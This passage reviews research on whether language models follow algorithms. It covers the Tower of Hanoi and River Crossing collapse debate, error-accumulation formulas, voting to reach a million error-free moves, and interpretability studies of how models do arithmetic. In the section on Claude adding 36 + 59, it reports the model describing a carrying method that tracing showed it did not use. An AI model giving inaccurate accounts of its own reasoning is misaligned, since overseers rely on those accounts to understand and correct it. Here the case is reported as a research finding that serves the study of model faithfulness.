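A public dispute over this ambiguity began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size.

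In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a row change places by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks in a given order.

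| Puzzle | Size *n* | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves | from 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor and agent pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | by 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

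The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move meant failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the extra reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

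The models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, although most were still far below the length limit. The shortening was most pronounced in o3-mini.

Finally, they put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the standard recursive algorithm, which moves ten disks by moving the top nine to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the nine on top of it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

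Shojaee and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models are weak at following logical steps. It is also evidence against the simplest version of the missing-procedure explanation, since a model that failed only because it didn't know the method should have done better once it was given the method. The same experiment with Checker Jumping is less informative, because the algorithm there tries each legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends, which leaves the model with nearly all of the searching to do.

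### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A three-person boat cannot get more than five pairs across under the rules, yet the models scored zero for failing with six or more. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists, and that reply is sound for the models they tested.

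Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 is enough for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13. The revised paper omits puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 or 5,100 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they misestimate how many tokens they can use. In one informal replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

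The positions of the mistakes count against that explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would have left an incomplete list of correct moves.

Other critics blamed the collapse on randomness in how models choose tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random choice was therefore not the cause, but occasional errors could still be, because the most probable token can be wrong.

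Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, and started each request from the position the last one had reached. Attempts still failed consistently from about eight disks. The model also wrote less per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve, even though each answer was short. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse: they began to struggle at four disks, and mostly made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

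By contrast, once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited River Crossing to solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. The solution to these puzzles is long but repetitive. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the solver can repeat this until everyone is over, with every actor next to their own agent throughout. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of moves solve them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles.

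Models might also fail because they lose track of where the disks are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) used a program that kept track of the board, blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after every move. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. The models went round in loops. When a model returned to an earlier position in the eight-disk puzzle, about 40% of the time it repeated a sequence of moves it had already tried.

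I think this is better evidence than the original result that the models lacked a procedure. The Tower of Hanoi can be solved from any legal position, so with illegal moves blocked, no single mistake could make the puzzle unsolvable. A system whose method worked from every position would have recovered. But Su and colleagues tested only two models, both now old, and ran each condition once.

### Does writing a program count?

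Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. A full list would have 32,767 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were right nearly every time and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is believable because the program is a few lines long and is a standard exercise for students.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the tested system includes. If it includes a computer that runs the model's code, the system solves the puzzle with a recursive program that is correct for any number of disks, which is an algorithm by any definition. Someone who just wants the puzzle solved should judge that larger system, since they are free to use it.

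If the system is the model alone, the program shows that the model can state the method, but not that it uses the method when it lists moves. A person may likewise be able to recite the rules of long division and still divide by trial and error. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point in defending their ban on tools, which they compare to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. They also note that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, which seems right. A model may have recalled the Hanoi program whole, so requesting a program under an unfamiliar rule would better test whether it can devise an algorithm.

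They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code. This argument is less convincing, because writing the Hanoi program takes a handful of decisions, and the computer carries out the thousands of steps needed to run it.

Code also can't replace all of the model's own work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that many steps are too fuzzy to program, such as choosing a flight by weighing times, baggage rules and reviews. They add that a model which calls tools still has to call the right ones in the right order. Scores with and without tools measure different things, so it is reasonable to want both.

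### What small slips add up to

Suppose a system makes each move correctly with probability *p*, its slips are independent of one another, and any slip ruins the attempt. Its chance of getting *n* moves right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of success = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

A system that is right 99.9% of the time on each move solves the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. The last column of this table uses a lower accuracy, one slip in about 150 moves:

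| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.33% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0 |

Every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes the success rate drop sharply when plotted against the number of disks. I chose the rate in the last column to match the 18.2% that DeepSeek-R1 scored with eight disks. At that rate, it should solve nine disks 3% of the time, so it would fail all of 25 attempts about 43% of the time. R1's reported collapse at nine disks is therefore unsurprising, even if its method was sound and nothing changed between eight and nine.

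At the same rate, half of all first mistakes would fall within the first 104 moves of a long puzzle. With ten disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves. They reasonably take early mistakes as evidence against output limits as the cause, but slips would also produce early mistakes.

A constant rate of slips doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the shortest solution for ten, because the solver must first move the ten smallest disks to the third peg. Claude therefore failed on an opening no harder than the one it had managed with ten disks. Either the larger puzzle made slips more likely, or Claude approached it by a different route.

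Slips don't explain the shrinking chains of thought either, because a system that carried out the same method at every size would write more for a longer puzzle. Nor can they explain why Claude was nearly perfect on a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but usually went wrong by the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare online. Another, which fits a distinction Lawsen draws, is that a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas the other puzzles may require search.

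### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues turned the formula round to find how long a task can be before success drops to a chosen level *s*:

number of steps = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the same chance of success extends to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore multiply the length of a feasible task by ten, while barely changing the score on a test made of short problems.

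They then measured execution alone, with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 42 and "grape" for −17, the total is 42 after "apple" and 25 after "grape".

Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters took this test without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models would have looked almost flawless if they had been tested only on short tasks, and long tasks alone would have made them seem unable to add.

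Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried forward don't explain the decline. Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these two effects, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

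The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so length alone hardly reduced their accuracy, but errors in the record did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

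Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because they worked out each turn afresh without going back over their earlier totals.

When one error leads to others, the later errors can keep a system from recovering. They don't affect a score that requires a perfect run, because the attempt fails at the first mistake. This effect may be part of the reason the models in the experiment by Su and colleagues kept looping, since their prompts contained every move they had made so far, including the useless ones.

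In a last test, Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Words in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

None of the large models tested could manage more than six without a chain of thought. If GPT-5 made errors independently and at a constant rate, its score would imply about one error in 9,750 steps. However, the steps don't have to be sequential, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups.

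This experiment shows that a model can have the plan and all the facts it needs, succeed at the first step, and still fail a long task. Sinha and colleagues infer that models failed the Tower of Hanoi in the same way, since they began correctly and continued for many moves. I think that is likely, but the explanation doesn't apply to River Crossing, where the models had no plan to execute and went wrong almost at once.

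### Mistakes that build up in attention

The formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup> assumes that a model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, regardless of what happened in the other steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fitted their data badly and proposed an alternative based on how attention works. At each step of a sum, a model needs to read only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but its attention also picks up a little from all the irrelevant ones. This noise grows with the length of the text, and the model writes a wrong token once the noise passes some threshold.

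They turn this into a formula in four steps. The model's internal result differs from the ideal one by some error. The output is wrong if the error, at its largest point in the answer, exceeds the threshold. That error has *q* separate components, each following a bell curve centred on zero. And the variance of each component grows with the square of the length, because the same small misreading happens again and again and pushes in the same direction. The chance that the error never crosses the threshold is then

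accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q* ÷ 2*rc*²) ÷ Γ(*q*/2)

Here *c* is the length of the task, *r* measures the noise and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The function γ(*x*, *y*) is the area under the curve *t*<sup>*x*−1</sup>*e*<sup>−*t*</sup> between 0 and *y*, and Γ(*x*) is the whole area, so the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

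accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

With *r* at 0.0001, a task of length 100 has *rc*² = 1, and accuracy is 63%. The table compares this with constant slips that also give 63% at length 100:

| Length | Constant slips | Noise that builds up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

When noise builds up, the system is almost perfect on short tasks, but its accuracy falls quickly as tasks get longer. A tester who tried only lengths 50 and 200 might conclude that it had a method for short problems and none for long ones, even though it was doing the same thing at both lengths.

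Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the models listed only the first *c* moves for ten disks. Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't recall a memorised solution. They also gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move, which was to write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

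The formula fitted nearly all of the results well, and accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell in the same way as in the Apple experiments. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that this collapse came from accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning. They say the same about multiplication, which Dziri and colleagues had used to argue that models can't combine steps.

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers. Its accuracy went up and down erratically as the numbers got longer. The formula assumes a single procedure for all lengths, so Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini was using different procedures for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that never used the word "addition" and made the model split each number into digits and process them in a fixed way. With that prompt, Gemini's accuracy followed the formula's curve.

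The new prompt changed the method and also made the model write out each digit separately, which removes any difficulty caused by the way tokens split up long numbers.

### What a smooth curve can establish

A good fit does not prove that an algorithm is present. For the adder that looks only three columns ahead for a carry, each further column adds about the same small risk of error. Its accuracy on random sums therefore declines as smoothly as that of an adder that follows the full algorithm but makes occasional random mistakes. But its errors are systematic, and it gets a sum wrong every time a carry travels farther than it looks.

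The formula also has two adjustable numbers, so it can match many gradual declines. Raju and Netrapalli found that a version in which the misreadings are independent, so that the variance grows with the length instead of its square, fitted about equally well overall. They preferred the square because its values of *q* were easier to interpret. If the data can't distinguish between these two accounts of the noise, they are weak evidence about what procedure the noise is disturbing.

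If a system's method stopped working at a certain length, its accuracy would drop suddenly there. This happened to the small transformers trained on parity, a few tokens beyond their training length. A gradual decline is evidence against such a limit, and an erratic decline like Gemini's is evidence against the use of a single method.

Changing the task is more revealing than fitting a curve to it. If stray attention causes the mistakes, making the relevant tokens easier to find should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 352 became 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then scored higher than it had before, and higher than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. Column labels had similarly helped small transformers with addition.

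### A million moves without a mistake

If slips are the problem, catching them should allow much longer solutions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model without extended reasoning.

Each call to the model asked for one move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passed to the next call. For every move, the program collected several answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were wrong more often.

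Voting is surprisingly powerful here. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, all the wrong ones agree with each other, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes. Then the vote goes the right way with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

For an accuracy of 99.9% per answer, the chance of getting every move right is:

| Lead needed | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
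|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer counts) | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Voting works only if the errors are slips. If a model followed a faulty rule, it would make the same mistake each time it met the same position, and voting would not correct it. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong in both runs, which is good evidence that the errors were slips. This pattern did not quite hold for every move in the full puzzle, where one move needed 18 rounds of voting before an answer was far enough ahead.

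The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. So with a clear strategy and a short prompt, choosing a move is no harder for the model in a large puzzle than in a small one. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the models also made one move at a time while a program tracked the board, but their prompts included their whole history and there was no voting to catch mistakes.

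The million moves are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because people supplied the strategy, divided the problem into single moves and wrote the program that kept everything in order. The complete system carries out an algorithm, but the model only applies a stated rule to one position, which is closer to looking up one column of a sum than to adding two long numbers. Meyerson and colleagues accept this division. They set out to test execution and left the discovery of a strategy to other work.

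### Hard puzzles with short answers

Sudoku avoids the problem of long answers, because a completed grid has only 81 digits. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, report that without worked examples, the frontier language models of 2026 solved 44% to 68% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard grids. Their own network, which has only 800,000 parameters and was built to alternate deduction with search, solved 99.99% of the same collection.

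The language models did far better on snowflake Sudoku, a variant with triangular cells arranged in hexagons, solving 96 to 100% of the puzzles. Each puzzle has its own randomly grown layout, so stored answers are unlikely to explain the success. The puzzles are much easier than those in Sudoku-Extreme, but solving them takes more than the two simplest Sudoku techniques.

Slips in writing out the grid can't explain the gap, because a model that made one slip per thousand digits would still complete 92% of grids correctly. But when a puzzle forces the solver to guess and backtrack, the search before the answer can take thousands of steps, and slips could accumulate there unseen. Repeated attempts would help show whether a model is slipping or lacks a technique. Slips should cause failures on different grids each time, while a missing technique should cause repeated failures on the grids that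 need it.

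## Comparing the verdict with the model's internals

Researchers can check a verdict based on a model's behaviour by looking inside the model. If they have its parameters, they can record every number it computes while it works out 226 − 68, change some of those numbers and see whether the answer changes. So far they have done this thoroughly only for small tasks, mainly arithmetic and board games. On those tasks, a model's overall score has been a poor guide to how it reaches its answers, and its pattern of errors has been a somewhat better one.

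### Patching and ablation

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of *neurons* as well as attention. A neuron compares its input with a pattern learned in training and produces a number, its *activation*, which is larger when the match is closer. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the layer's output. This can raise or lower the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

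*Activation patching* measures how much one part of a model matters to an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it on problems such as 226 − 68 = 158:

1. Run the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and record its activations.
2. Run it on 226 − 68 and note the probabilities of 158 and 38.
3. Run it on 226 − 68 again, but give one component the activation it had for 21 + 17.
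4. See how far the probability of 158 has fallen and that of 38 has risen.
5. Repeat for every component, and average over many pairs of problems.

The size of the effect is the average of two proportional changes:

effect = ½ × (rise in P(38) ÷ P(38) before + fall in P(158) ÷ P(158) after)

If a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the fall divided by the new probability is 1 and the rise divided by the original probability is 2. The effect is the average of the two, 1.5.

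In an ablation, experimenters instead set a component's activation to zero or to its average over many problems, and see whether the answer goes wrong. They can also do the reverse and ablate everything except a chosen set of components, which shows whether that set is enough by itself. Researchers call a small set that is enough a *circuit*, and they measure how nearly enough it is by its *faithfulness*:

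faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. If the full model gets a problem right, its term is 1. If ablating everything gives 0.2 and the circuit alone gives 0.968, the faithfulness is (0.968 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.96.

### How four models subtract 68 from 226

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to add, subtract, multiply or divide two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and answer immediately.

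In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the second half of the model then raise the logit of the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. The researchers describe this as accounting for 96% of the model's performance, but the circuit alone doesn't necessarily get 96% of the problems right. A score below 1 on a problem means that some wrong answer has a higher logit than the correct one, perhaps only slightly, so an average of 0.96 could come from a few bad failures or many near misses.

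In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a certain digit in the answer. Together, such rules could identify an answer like 158 without any one of them having to single it out. For example, a rule favouring answers from 150 to 180 and another favouring answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 would also fit a third rule favouring answers that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 9.

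The researchers sorted such rules into types: number ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated answers. To test whether a neuron matched a rule, they compared the problems the rule covers with the same number of problems that activated the neuron most. They counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule.

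That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had many rules to try, including 83 remainder rules for each number in a problem. Their two ablation experiments are better evidence. In the first, they disabled all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they took one problem at a time and disabled neurons from several of the rules that covered it. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

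The models' scores varied enormously (accuracy in per cent):

| | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97 | 96 | 84 | 92 |
| Llama3-70B | 97 | 99 | 99 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 4 | 27 | 75 |
| GPT-J | 23 | 9 | 46 | 64 |

(Half of the division problems have the answer 0, which flatters the weaker models.)

The experiments pointed to a bag of heuristics in both Llama3-70B and Pythia, although someone who saw only the subtraction scores might conclude that Llama3-70B had learned a method and Pythia had not. The models seem to differ in how well developed their heuristics are.

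Missing rules don't fully explain Llama3-8B's errors, either. Problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons together promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. To a tester who sees only the model's answers, this weaker support could look much like an execution slip, because it may cause an error on one problem but not on neighbouring ones, with no missing rule to find.

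These findings apply to short sums in which each number, including the answer, had to fit into a single token, and the models could not write a chain of thought. The carrying method works on separate digits, but Llama 3 receives 226 as one token, so it would first have to work out the digits. The researchers point out that a model whose tokens are single digits might do arithmetic differently.

### The same neurons in words and code

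A drop in accuracy after a change of wording may not mean that the model has switched to another method. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in three small Llama models, using the same problems written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. In multiplication, Llama-3-8B got 75% right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

The most important neurons overlapped across the three forms. When the researchers ablated all the later neurons except the shared ones, the models still did well at addition and subtraction, but ablating only the shared ones seriously harmed performance. For problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in symbols, the researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures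 in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from different activity in one circuit, not from different circuits. The same neurons clearly take part, but the transplant came from the later layers, where the answer is already taking shape, so it may have supplied the answer itself. The transplant shows that these neurons can produce the right answer when they receive the right input, but the original fault could still have been earlier, for instance in how the model read the problem. Also, on average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three forms.

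A drop in performance after a surface change is a real flaw, but it is weak evidence that the model uses one method for symbols and another for words.

### What Claude does with 36 + 59

Neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* therefore introduces a method that trains a more readable *replacement model* to imitate the original's neurons. Its units, called features, each tend to represent one recognisable thing. The researchers trace which features influence which others, then strengthen or suppress the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether the answer changes as expected.

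In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, since a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The adding machine that combined a last digit with a size estimate worked in much the same way.

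The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it computed the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before and no carrying. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions and learned to add separately, from whatever made its predictions more accurate. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

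One part of this mechanism was surprisingly general. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so probably ended at minute 45. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

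So if a model consistently succeeded when a behavioural test changed the setting of a sum, researchers could rightly conclude that it had a reusable way of adding last digits, but not that it carried digits from one column to the next.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two systems can also use different general procedures. The standard example is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and described two methods the networks used. Both methods begin by placing the numbers evenly round a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

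The *clock* method adds the angles. Here they come to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

The *pizza* method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is on a line through the centre of the circle at an angle of 15°. The halfway points of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 5 and 8, are on the same line. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the point is closest to.

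In both methods, each candidate answer *c* to *a* + *b* gets a score, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the same for every *c*, so it does not change which answer scores highest. It only reduces that answer's margin over the others when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, the halfway point is the centre and the method gives no answer. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite on one circle are closer on another. When the researchers left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with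 three.

Counting right answers would not distinguish a good clock network from a good pizza network, but Zhong and colleagues found a difference in the logits. They calculated how much the correct answer's logit varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, relative to how much it varied overall. A value of 0 would mean that distance explained all the variation. The value was 0.17 in their main pizza network, which had attention fixed at a constant, and 0.85 in their main clock network, which had ordinary attention. A behavioural test that recorded confidence as well as answers could detect the same difference without examining the network's internals.

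Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed 703 trained networks, looking at whole groups of neurons at once. They found the pizza's halfway points in networks with ordinary attention too, including a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

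*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as using an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only positive whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows down the answer differently, and the network adds the groups' scores together.

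The later studies make a good case that the two kinds of network have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But the logits of the two original networks depend on distance to very different degrees. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much two circuits must differ before they count as different algorithms. More measurements of the same networks may not settle this question.

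### Predicting failures

A correct account of how a model solves problems should predict which new ones it will get wrong. Sometimes a well-chosen guess about the heuristic is enough to do this. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) considers a rule for the first digit of a sum that uses only the next column to the right to determine the carry. The rule gets the first digit right 97% of the time with two numbers but only 88% with four, because the carry can then be as large as 3 and one column is less often enough to determine it. The rule accounted for much of the decline in Mistral and Gemma models' accuracy when they had more numbers to add.

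In other cases researchers had to examine the model's internals. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer trained to add. They found that the model processed the digit positions in parallel and used different algorithms for different positions. They also used this analysis to identify and explain a rare kind of sum on which the model did badly. Similarly, researchers used ablation to distinguish sorting models that would handle longer lists from those that would not.

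Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict individual answers in a larger model, the version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions. They used five tasks:

- PriceTag: say whether a price lies between two limits.
- Indirect Object Identification: complete a sentence with the right one of two names.
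- RAVEL: recall facts about things such as cities.
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.
- UnlearnHP: follow an instruction not to use knowledge of Harry Potter.

For each task, they started with a simple theory of the steps involved. For PriceTag, the theory was that the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. They then searched the model's activations for the part that held each of these intermediate results. To test the theory, they swapped that part between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

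They next changed details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol, the language or the spelling, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong. Their most successful method was *counterfactual simulation*. To check an answer about a price in lira, they copied the intermediate result from the lira run into runs on several dollar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then responded as expected under the theory, they predicted that the lira answer was right. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer. Another method, *value probing*, takes less computation. They trained a simple classifier to read the intermediate result and predicted an error when the reading was unclear.

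They measured success with the AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

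Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC on the altered inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best in eight of the ten conditions. When the currency changed, for instance, it reached 0.86, while the model's own confidence in its answers reached only 0.63. Confidence was fairly reliable on familiar prompts but much less so on unfamiliar ones.

The method needs a good theory of the task. On ordinary MMLU questions, it did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). Questions on law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the theory could not include much about how the model answers them.

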